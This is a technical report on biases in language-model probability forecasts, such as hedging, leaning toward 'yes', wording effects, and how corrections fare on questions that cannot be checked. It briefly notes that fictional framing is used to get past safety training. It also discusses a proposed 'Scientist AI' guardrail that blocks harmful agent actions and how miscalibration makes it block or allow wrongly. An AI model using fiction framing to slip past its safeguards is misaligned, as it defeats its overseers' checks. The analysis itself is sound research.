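With Mantic's tools, the model describes a distribution over when the event will next occur, as a mixture of scenarios, instead of writing a probability. The software then calculates the probability for the deadline from that distribution, so within one run a later deadline never gets a lower probability than an earlier one. The software can also return probabilities such as 0.3 percent, which a two-digit answer template cannot express.

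Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on prediction-market questions and news headlines. According to Metaculus, similar training has brought small open models near the previous generation of closed ones, though some results rest on private backtests. Metaculus cites one trained model, Foresight-32B, that scored 0.179 on its questions, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model that was only prompted. The difference is more than twice the gain from the best prompt in the 37-prompt study, although it is between different models.

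*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model became more accurate and better calibrated after training on questions generated from daily news, in which the model has to supply the answer. Calibration also improved on exams in science and general knowledge, which suggests that the model learned something about its own reliability and not just the base rates of news events.

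The same project checked coherence on predictions for 2025 to 2028, and there the results split. *OpenForecaster*, its online summary, reports that training changed the guaranteed-profit measure of contradictions by these amounts:

| Rule | Change after training |
|---|---|
| An event and another that includes it | −67% |
| Paraphrases | −33% |
| All rules together | −15% |
| Negation pairs | +46% |

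This pattern could arise if training raised or lowered the probability of every statement by the same amount. Paraphrases would still agree, but the probabilities of a question and its opposite would move away from summing to 1. This is a guess, because the published changes don't show whether the sums rose or fell. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent such a shift, because the reward scores each question alone.

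### Whether safety training causes hedging

The prompt studies can't directly test Halawi and colleagues' suggestion that safety training makes models hedge, because none of them includes a base model, which is trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as an assistant.

The existing direct comparisons use exam questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the base model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy, and that later training made the match much worse. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that training on human ratings also worsened calibration, and that dividing the model's log odds by about 2.5 (a slope of 0.4) mostly repaired it. The training had pushed the model's probabilities too far from 50%, which is the reverse of hedging.

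These results are weak evidence against the hypothesis. They concern next-token probabilities on questions with known answers, while forecasting studies mostly use probabilities that the model writes out for events whose outcomes aren't yet known. A model can be overconfident in its next-token probabilities and underconfident in its written forecasts. Turning a base model into an assistant also combines many kinds of training, so even a clear difference between the two would not show that safety training caused it.

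Fictional prompts offer an indirect test of whether safety training causes hedging. People often wrap a request in fiction to get past that training, so if it caused hedging, a fictional frame should reduce it. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* tried a narrative prompt while holding the news constant, and the models did worse. The narrative prompt also left two Claude models underconfident, so the fictional frame went with more hedging. But writing a story is a different task from forecasting, which may also explain the result.

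Refusal rates are another weak clue that general caution doesn't pull forecasts toward 50 percent. In the 37-prompt study, GPT-4o declined 4.3 percent of requests and Llama 3.1 405B only 0.8 percent. If caution had that effect, GPT-4o's forecasts should have been closer to 50 percent, but Schoenegger and colleagues found little difference between the models' distributions.

A before-and-after experiment needs an open model whose developer has released both the base version and the fully trained one. A third version, trained to follow instructions but without the safety examples, would isolate the effect of those examples, the suspected cause. Getting a usable number from the base model is hard because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Researchers usually show it a few solved examples first, but the examples can change the answers. When Schoenegger and colleagues added three sample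 forecasts, of 65, 40 and 55 percent, the average forecast rose from 45.3 to 47.2 percent.

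## What the biases mean for questions that cannot be checked

Most corrections need known outcomes, either to fit a slope and an intercept or to show that a fixed slope helped. But people want probabilities for unresolvable questions, whose outcomes nobody will know in time to score or correct the forecaster. These questions come in four main kinds.

| Kind | Example | Closest questions with known outcomes |
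|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Would the two countries have gone to war without the treaty? | What happened to the control group in an experiment |
| Too distant | Will any G20 country have abolished cash by 2060? | The same question with a deadline next year |
| Too vague | Will AI weaken democracy? | Precise questions that each cover part of it |
| Answered after the decision | Will this supplier go bankrupt by December, if the contract needs signing in January? | The same question about suppliers in earlier years |

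A buyer who asks about suppliers every January can score last year's forecasts, so corrections to this year's can be based on very similar questions. Counterfactual questions are the hardest, because an experiment shows what would have happened to a group but almost never what would have happened in one historical case. A conditional question can also become counterfactual if its condition is not met. Alur and colleagues, who limited their system to unconditional yes-or-no questions, give the example of predicting Donald Trump's approval rating if the US enters a recession. If no recession comes, nobody can score the forecast.

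Some proposals for safer AI depend on answers like these. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that builds explanations of the world and answers questions with probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. Software would block the action if that probability was too high. Nobody could check the forecast for a blocked action, because the action never happened.

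### The argument for borrowing a correction

A user who suspects a bias in such answers might borrow a correction from resolved questions. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. The bias comes from how the model answers, not from the subject of the question.
2. It therefore has the same size on unresolvable questions as on resolved ones.
3. A correction fitted to resolved questions therefore also suits unresolvable ones.

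The argument works best when the cause of a bias clearly has nothing to do with the subject of the question. Murphy's software would raise any submitted forecast below 2 percent to 2 percent, whether the question was about next week or about a treaty that nobody signed. The effect of a two-digit template would also be the same on any subject.

Hedging is a harder case, because how much a model hedges seems to depend on how much it knows. Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without search on live prediction markets. On the 64 markets that closed within about two weeks, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. If every forecast made without search moves the same fraction of the way toward 50 percent, the Brier score is a quadratic function of that fraction. The two known points on the curve, 0.361 for no move and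 0.25 for a full move, imply that the best correction would have moved each forecast at least 72 percent of the way to 50 percent, the opposite of extremizing.

Sixty-four markets is a small sample, and questions that close within days depend heavily on the latest news. The system's usual last step also moves the forecast closer to 0 or 1, which may have made the score without search worse. But other studies of models without news had similar results. The five models that Nel tested on Kalshi questions were overconfident, and the forecasts in the 37-prompt study needed a slope of about 0.8. By contrast, the system with search did best with a slope of 2.27 on its resolved questions.

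No search can find an article that settles a counterfactual question or a question about 2060, so a model with search may forecast these questions more like a model without it. If so, using a slope estimated from questions with plenty of news to correct its forecasts would push them in the wrong direction.

### How a correction fared on new questions

Alur and colleagues tested whether a correction fitted to one set of questions works on another. They fitted several corrections to questions that Halawi and colleagues had collected, and applied them to the 498 ForecastBench questions. For comparison, they also fitted each correction to the ForecastBench questions, leaving out the question being corrected.

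| Correction | Fitted to ForecastBench | Fitted to the other question set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | 0.1140 |
| Fixed slope of √3, no fitting | 0.1076 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line through the probabilities | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling kept about half of its gain when it was fitted to the other question set. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never slopes downward, lost nearly all of its gain. A more flexible correction can fit peculiarities of one question set that do not carry over to another. The fixed slope, which was not fitted to any question set, did better than every correction fitted to the other set.

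The test may have understated how well the borrowed corrections work. According to Paleka and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues' questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Alur and colleagues give the knowledge cutoff of o3, their main model, as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another. With either cutoff, o3 may have known some of the answers. A model that knows an answer but states 90 percent appears to be hedging, so the fitted slope would have been too high for questions about events after the cutoff.

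In another respect the test was too easy, because both sets contain only questions that can be checked. Halawi and colleagues took all their questions from forecasting platforms, while only 76 of the 498 ForecastBench questions come from such platforms, which may explain part of the lost gain. Questions about counterfactuals or the distant future probably differ even more from the questions used to fit any correction, so more of the gain could be lost on them.

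A user can look for that loss by fitting a correction to one group of resolved questions and testing it on the group most like the unresolvable ones. For distant questions, the user would fit it to short deadlines and test it on longer ones. ForecastBench's dataset questions ask about up to eight dates, as far as ten years ahead, but in Murphy's data only the dates 7, 30 and 90 days ahead had arrived. A correction that fails between 7 and 90 days should not be used for ten-year forecasts, and success over that range does not show that it works beyond 90 days.

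### What else a fitted correction picks up

A correction fitted to outcomes corrects everything that separates the forecasts from the recorded answers, including things that are not the model's fault.

The recorded answers used to score forecasts are sometimes wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved markets mistakenly or controversially, and that using a search system to resolve generated questions produced errors in 1 to 5 percent of cases. Suppose 3 percent of answers are recorded the wrong way round. Events with a true probability of 0.1 percent will then appear to happen about 3.1 percent of the time, and a correction that fits the records well will raise accurate forecasts of 0.1 percent to about 3 percent. This improves the score on questions with recorded answers, but it makes the forecasts less accurate on questions that cannot be checked, where the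 user wants the true probability.

The outcomes also come from a single period of history. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions asked shortly before the 2024 US presidential election depended on who would win. Suppose the election was even, and each of 100 policies had a 90 percent chance of going ahead under one candidate and a 30 percent chance under the other. The right forecast for each policy before the election was 60 percent. If the first candidate wins, about 90 policies go ahead, and the forecasts look underconfident, as if their log-odds needed a slope of 5.4. If the second wins, about 30 go ahead, and the same forecasts look overconfident. Because all 100 outcomes depend on the election, they provide little more than one independent observation.

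The mix of questions also matters, because the same system can err in opposite directions on different sources. Paleka and colleagues describe a ForecastBench question pool in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions come from one database of armed conflicts and follow a few templates. Manifold includes personal questions, such as whether the person who wrote the question will go to the gym. Paleka and colleagues find little evidence that good results on current benchmarks carry over to forecasting in general, and the same doubt applies to a slope fitted on those benchmarks.

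### Estimating hedging without outcomes

Some biases can be detected from the answers alone. Asking a model both a question and its negation reveals acquiescence, but not hedging. This works for any question that has a clear opposite, including a counterfactual one.

Sets of three or more exclusive outcomes do show hedging, and they can also give an estimate of its size. Suppose the right probabilities are 80, 10 and 10 percent, and the model divides all log odds by √3. It then states 69, 22 and 22 percent, which sum to 1.13. Since the right probabilities must sum to 1, a user can try different slopes until the corrected forecasts do. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the stated log odds, the slope a should satisfy

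σ(a × L₁) + σ(a × L₂) + σ(a × L₃) = 1

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log odds back into a probability.

| Slope tried | Corrected forecasts | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69%, 22%, 22% | 1.13 |
| 1.5 | 77%, 13%, 13% | 1.03 |
| 1.73 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 83%, 7%, 7% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 92%, 2%, 2% | 0.96 |
| 10 | over 99.9%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 |

The last row is a trap. Any slope large enough to turn the favorite into a near-certainty also gives a sum close to 1. A user should therefore fit one slope to many sets together and include sets without a favorite, where a huge slope would drive every forecast to 0. When all n outcomes in a set are equally likely and the model gives each of them the probability s, the equation has a simple solution:

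a = ln(n − 1) / ln((1 − s)/s)

For three equally likely outcomes that a model puts at 40 percent each, the slope is ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 1.71.

The number of sets needed depends on how much the answers vary between runs. If each answer varies by 10 percentage points, estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 80 sets like the one in the table, or about 30 sets of three equally likely outcomes. Getting similar precision from resolved questions takes hundreds of questions, and the sets can be about the very subject whose questions cannot be checked.

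### What would spoil the estimate

The method treats any excess over 1 as hedging, but other biases also raise the sum. If the model is acquiescent and adds 0.2 to the log odds of every answer on top of its hedging, it will state 73, 26 and 26 percent. The equation then gives a slope of about 10 instead of 1.73. Negation pairs can repair this. If the model gives p to a question and q to its opposite, the amount that the wording adds is

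c = (log odds of p + log odds of q) / 2

Here the model would assign 73 percent to the favorite and 35 percent to its opposite, which gives c = 0.2. Subtracting c from each stated log odds before solving for the slope brings the answer back to 1.73.

A wrong starting point does more damage, because negation pairs do not reveal it. Suppose a model treats each of three outcomes as a separate yes-or-no question, starts each at even odds instead of one in three, and then weighs the evidence correctly. It will state 89, 18 and 18 percent where 80, 10 and 10 are right. The sum is 1.25, which looks like strong hedging. But the favorite's probability is already too high, and a slope of √3 would raise it to 97 percent. When the starting point is the only error, no slope brings the sum to 1, which warns that something other than hedging is wrong. If the model also hedges, some slope may fit well enough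 to hide the problem.

A floor on low probabilities raises the sum over a long list of outcomes even when the favorite's probability is right. Question writers can also miss a possibility, so that the correct probabilities sum to less than 1. Each question has to be asked in a separate session, because a model that sees all three outcomes at once may adjust its numbers until they sum to 1, which hides the hedging without removing it.

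Data on GPT-5.1 suggest that these problems are common. Its probabilities for sets of exclusive outcomes summed to about 1.28 on average. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, extremizing with a slope of √3 reduced the squared error of those sums by only 5 percent, while averaging ten runs reduced it by 21 percent. The effect of averaging implies that random variation caused about a quarter of the original error of 0.224, and that the other 0.171 persisted in every run. If extremizing increased the random part by 61 percent, as it did for the negation error, it cut the persistent part by a quarter, to about 0.128. Extremizing would have removed almost all of the persistent part if it came from hedging of the size that √3 corrects. Most of GPT-5.1's excess therefore has another cause, such as starting every question from 50 percent, and someone who attributed the excess to hedging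 would have chosen a slope that was much too large.

The method also needs questions that can be divided into exclusive outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a set of such outcomes for 404 of the study's 1,587 questions, and 369 of those sets passed checking. A user can often divide an unresolvable question by hand, for example by asking whether the two countries would have had no war, a border clash or a full war.

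### What consistency cannot reveal

Consistency tests cannot show whether a forecaster is right. Suppose two models forecast what would happen without the treaty. One gives 80 percent to no war, 10 percent to a border clash and 10 percent to a full war, and the other gives 10, 10 and 80. Both sets sum to 1, so both models can answer every reversed, reworded and nested version of the question without contradicting themselves. At least one of them is badly wrong, but no further question of this kind will show which. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports that GPT-5.1's forecasts became perfectly coherent but less accurate after the model revised them to obey the consistency rules.

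The tests also don't establish the base rate, which is the share of questions whose true answer is yes. A researcher can count the yeses among resolved questions but not among counterfactual ones. The share also depends on who wrote the questions. A historian who asks only about treaties that seem to have mattered will get a higher share than one who picks treaties at random.

An intercept that suits one set of questions is therefore unsafe to use on the other. If the answer is yes to 70 percent of the historian's questions, the intercept of −0.85 that suits many forecasting questions lowers a forecast of 50 percent to 30 percent when it should raise it.

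### Market prices

Researchers who cannot wait for outcomes sometimes score forecasts against a substitute, most commonly a market price. Alur and colleagues did this for 1,750 markets that were still open. Against current prices, their system scored 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. The version with search also did better on the 64 closed markets, but the gap there was 0.261 rather than 0.039, so the price comparison understated how much worse the system was without search.

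Distance from the price can also exaggerate a forecaster's errors. If the best mixture of price and forecast gives the forecast a weight of w, then

forecast's Brier score − price's Brier score = (1 − 2w) × mean squared gap between them

When a forecast adds nothing to the market price, its weight w in the best mixture of the two is 0, and the mean squared gap between them equals how much worse the forecast's Brier score is than the price's. On 1,610 forecasts for markets that have since closed, Alur and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.1258 for their system and 0.1106 for the price, and the best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33. These figures imply a mean squared gap of about 0.045, but the system's score was only 0.015 worse. Scoring the system against the price would therefore have overstated its shortfall about threefold. This factor is rough because the weight could plausibly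 lie anywhere between 0.12 and 0.47.

Some market prices are even weaker benchmarks. On 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction platforms, the system was given the price and still scored better than it, 0.075 against 0.097 (lower is better). The best combination of the two gave the system's forecast a weight of 0.87. Scoring the system against those prices would have penalized it for the departures from them that made it more accurate.

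A model that finds a question's market price can copy it. Paleka and colleagues warn that this affects ForecastBench, which scores answers to unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast. A copying model would look perfect on those questions but would have nothing to copy on a question without a market.

Prices are least reliable for distant events, because correcting them ties up money. Suppose a market on an event in ten years pays no interest, and a trader is certain that the event will not happen. If she can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, a "no" share that pays $1 in ten years is worth only 68 cents to her today. She has no reason to push the price of "yes" below 32 percent, unless she expects to sell her shares earlier at a profit. A correct model forecast of 2 percent would then look far too low compared with the market price. Some platforms pay interest, which reduces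 the problem.

### Expert panels and early answers

A panel of human forecasters can answer questions that have no market, including vague and counterfactual ones. On the 76 resolved questions that had a market price, the median forecast of about eight superforecasters scored 0.074, much better than the price. But superforecasters earn that title on questions that resolve, so trusting them on questions that never will assumes that their skill carries over, just as trusting a model does. Alur and colleagues note that superforecasting ability in one field does not necessarily transfer to another, and that even specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field.

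Scoring models against a panel of forecasters can also pass on the panel's bias. The superforecasters' median forecasts were too close to 50 percent, and they scored best when their log odds were multiplied by 1.72. When the median was 69 percent, the right forecast was typically nearer 80 percent. Under squared error against the panel, a model would lose 0.012 for forecasting 80 percent and nothing for forecasting 69 percent.

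Scoring long-range questions before their deadlines relies on real events rather than substitutes, but the questions that have resolved by then are a misleading sample. If 100 events each have a 40 percent chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, about 12 will have happened after three years. Those 12 questions have resolved yes, and none has resolved no, because the other events still have seven years in which to happen. If a researcher scores only the resolved questions, correct forecasts of 40 percent will seem far too low. If the researcher counts the other 88 as no, the same forecasts will seem 28 points too high.

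Real question sets contain this error. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions from Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, at least 10 percent of the questions revealed their answers because they had already resolved.

They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of scoring. For distant events, a user can get the same effect by also asking for a forecast with a nearer deadline. In the example, the right forecast for three years is 12 percent, and a researcher can score it fairly once that time has passed. A model that gives a distribution over dates, as Mantic's system does, supplies the nearer forecast automatically. However, a good three-year forecast does not prove that the forecast for the remaining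 seven years is right.

### What to assume about hedging

A slope of √3 is not a good default for unresolvable questions. It has helped averages of several runs with search, on questions that had outcomes and plenty of news. Alur and colleagues also point out that such corrections help only when the forecast is already on the right side of 50 percent. The requirement is stricter than that. The slope moves a forecast of 60 percent to 67 percent, which lowers the Brier score only if events given 60 percent happen more than about 63 percent of the time. It moves a forecast of 80 percent to 92 percent, which helps only if events given 80 percent happen more than 86 percent of the time. Researchers can measure these frequencies on resolved questions, but users have to guess them for unresolvable ones.

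It is safer to work out the decision under both the stated forecast and the extremized one, such as a stated 30 percent and its extremized value of 19 percent. The bias matters only if the two forecasts lead to different decisions, in which case the right choice depends on something nobody has measured.

In a guardrail, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. If a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 percent probability of harm, a model that hedges by a factor of √3 in log-odds will give 4.5 percent when the correct probability is 0.5 percent, and the software will block an action it should allow. An overconfident model whose log-odds need to be multiplied by 0.7 will give 0.7 percent when the correct probability is 3 percent, and the software will allow an action it should block. A developer who knew that the model hedged by √3 could raise the limit from 1 to 6.6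 percent. But if the model did not hedge at all, the software would then allow actions with a 6 percent chance of harm.

Overconfidence will eventually show up as accidents among the allowed actions, but hedging will go unnoticed because the actions it wrongly blocks have no outcomes. The records will also cover only forecasts below the limit, so a slope fitted to them gives little information about forecasts above it. A developer could learn more by running a random sample of blocked actions in a simulation where they cannot cause harm.

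### What to assume about forecasts near 0 and 1

A forecast of 2 or 3 percent on a question that cannot be checked means little more than "unlikely." The number could come from a minimum set by the software, an answer template limited to two digits, a sensible allowance for misreading the question, or the model's tendency to avoid extremes. A calibration slope cannot distinguish these causes. Users should check the software's limits before interpreting the number, and a difference between two such forecasts does not show that one event is more likely than the other.

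Breaking a rare event into steps can reduce the error from hedging. Suppose a disaster requires three things to happen in turn, each with a 10 percent chance given the ones before, for an overall probability of 0.1 percent. A model that hedges by √3 will give 1.8 percent if asked about the disaster directly. If asked about the steps, it will give 22 percent for each, which multiplies to 1.1 percent, still about ten times too high. The greater benefit is that some steps may be ordinary events whose outcomes can be checked, so a user can measure the hedging on them and correct it before multiplying.

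### What to assume about a lean toward "yes"

A user can measure and correct the part of the lean that comes from wording by asking the model each unresolvable question and its negation. The user has to do this with the model they are using, because two Claude models leaned the other way in Cho and Koshiyama's tests.

Where the bias comes from a wrong base rate, a user should assume that the model starts too close to 50 percent unless the prompt gives it a better starting point. Finding a reference class, such as how often neighboring countries with a similar dispute and no treaty went to war, addresses the cause, which a borrowed intercept does not. If two reference classes give very different rates, the answer should include both.

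News coverage can raise forecasts about the future, but it may bias answers to counterfactual questions in a different way. Historians and reporters write about the treaty that countries signed and the peace that followed, which may make the actual outcome look more inevitable than it was. None of the studies of news and forecasting has tested this.

### What to assume about wording

The effect of wording is the only bias that is as easy to measure when a question cannot be checked as when it can. A user can ask the question in several equivalent forms, run each form several times, and see how much the answers vary. One answer to one version of the question is a poor basis for an important decision.

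If the average answers to two fair wordings differ by 20 percentage points, at least one of those averages is wrong by 10 or more. This spread gives only a minimum for the error, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording. When a question contains a vague phrase, such as "weaken democracy", the answers may also differ because each wording leads the model to a different meaning. Averaging them then mixes answers to different questions, so the user should first choose a meaning and ask about that.
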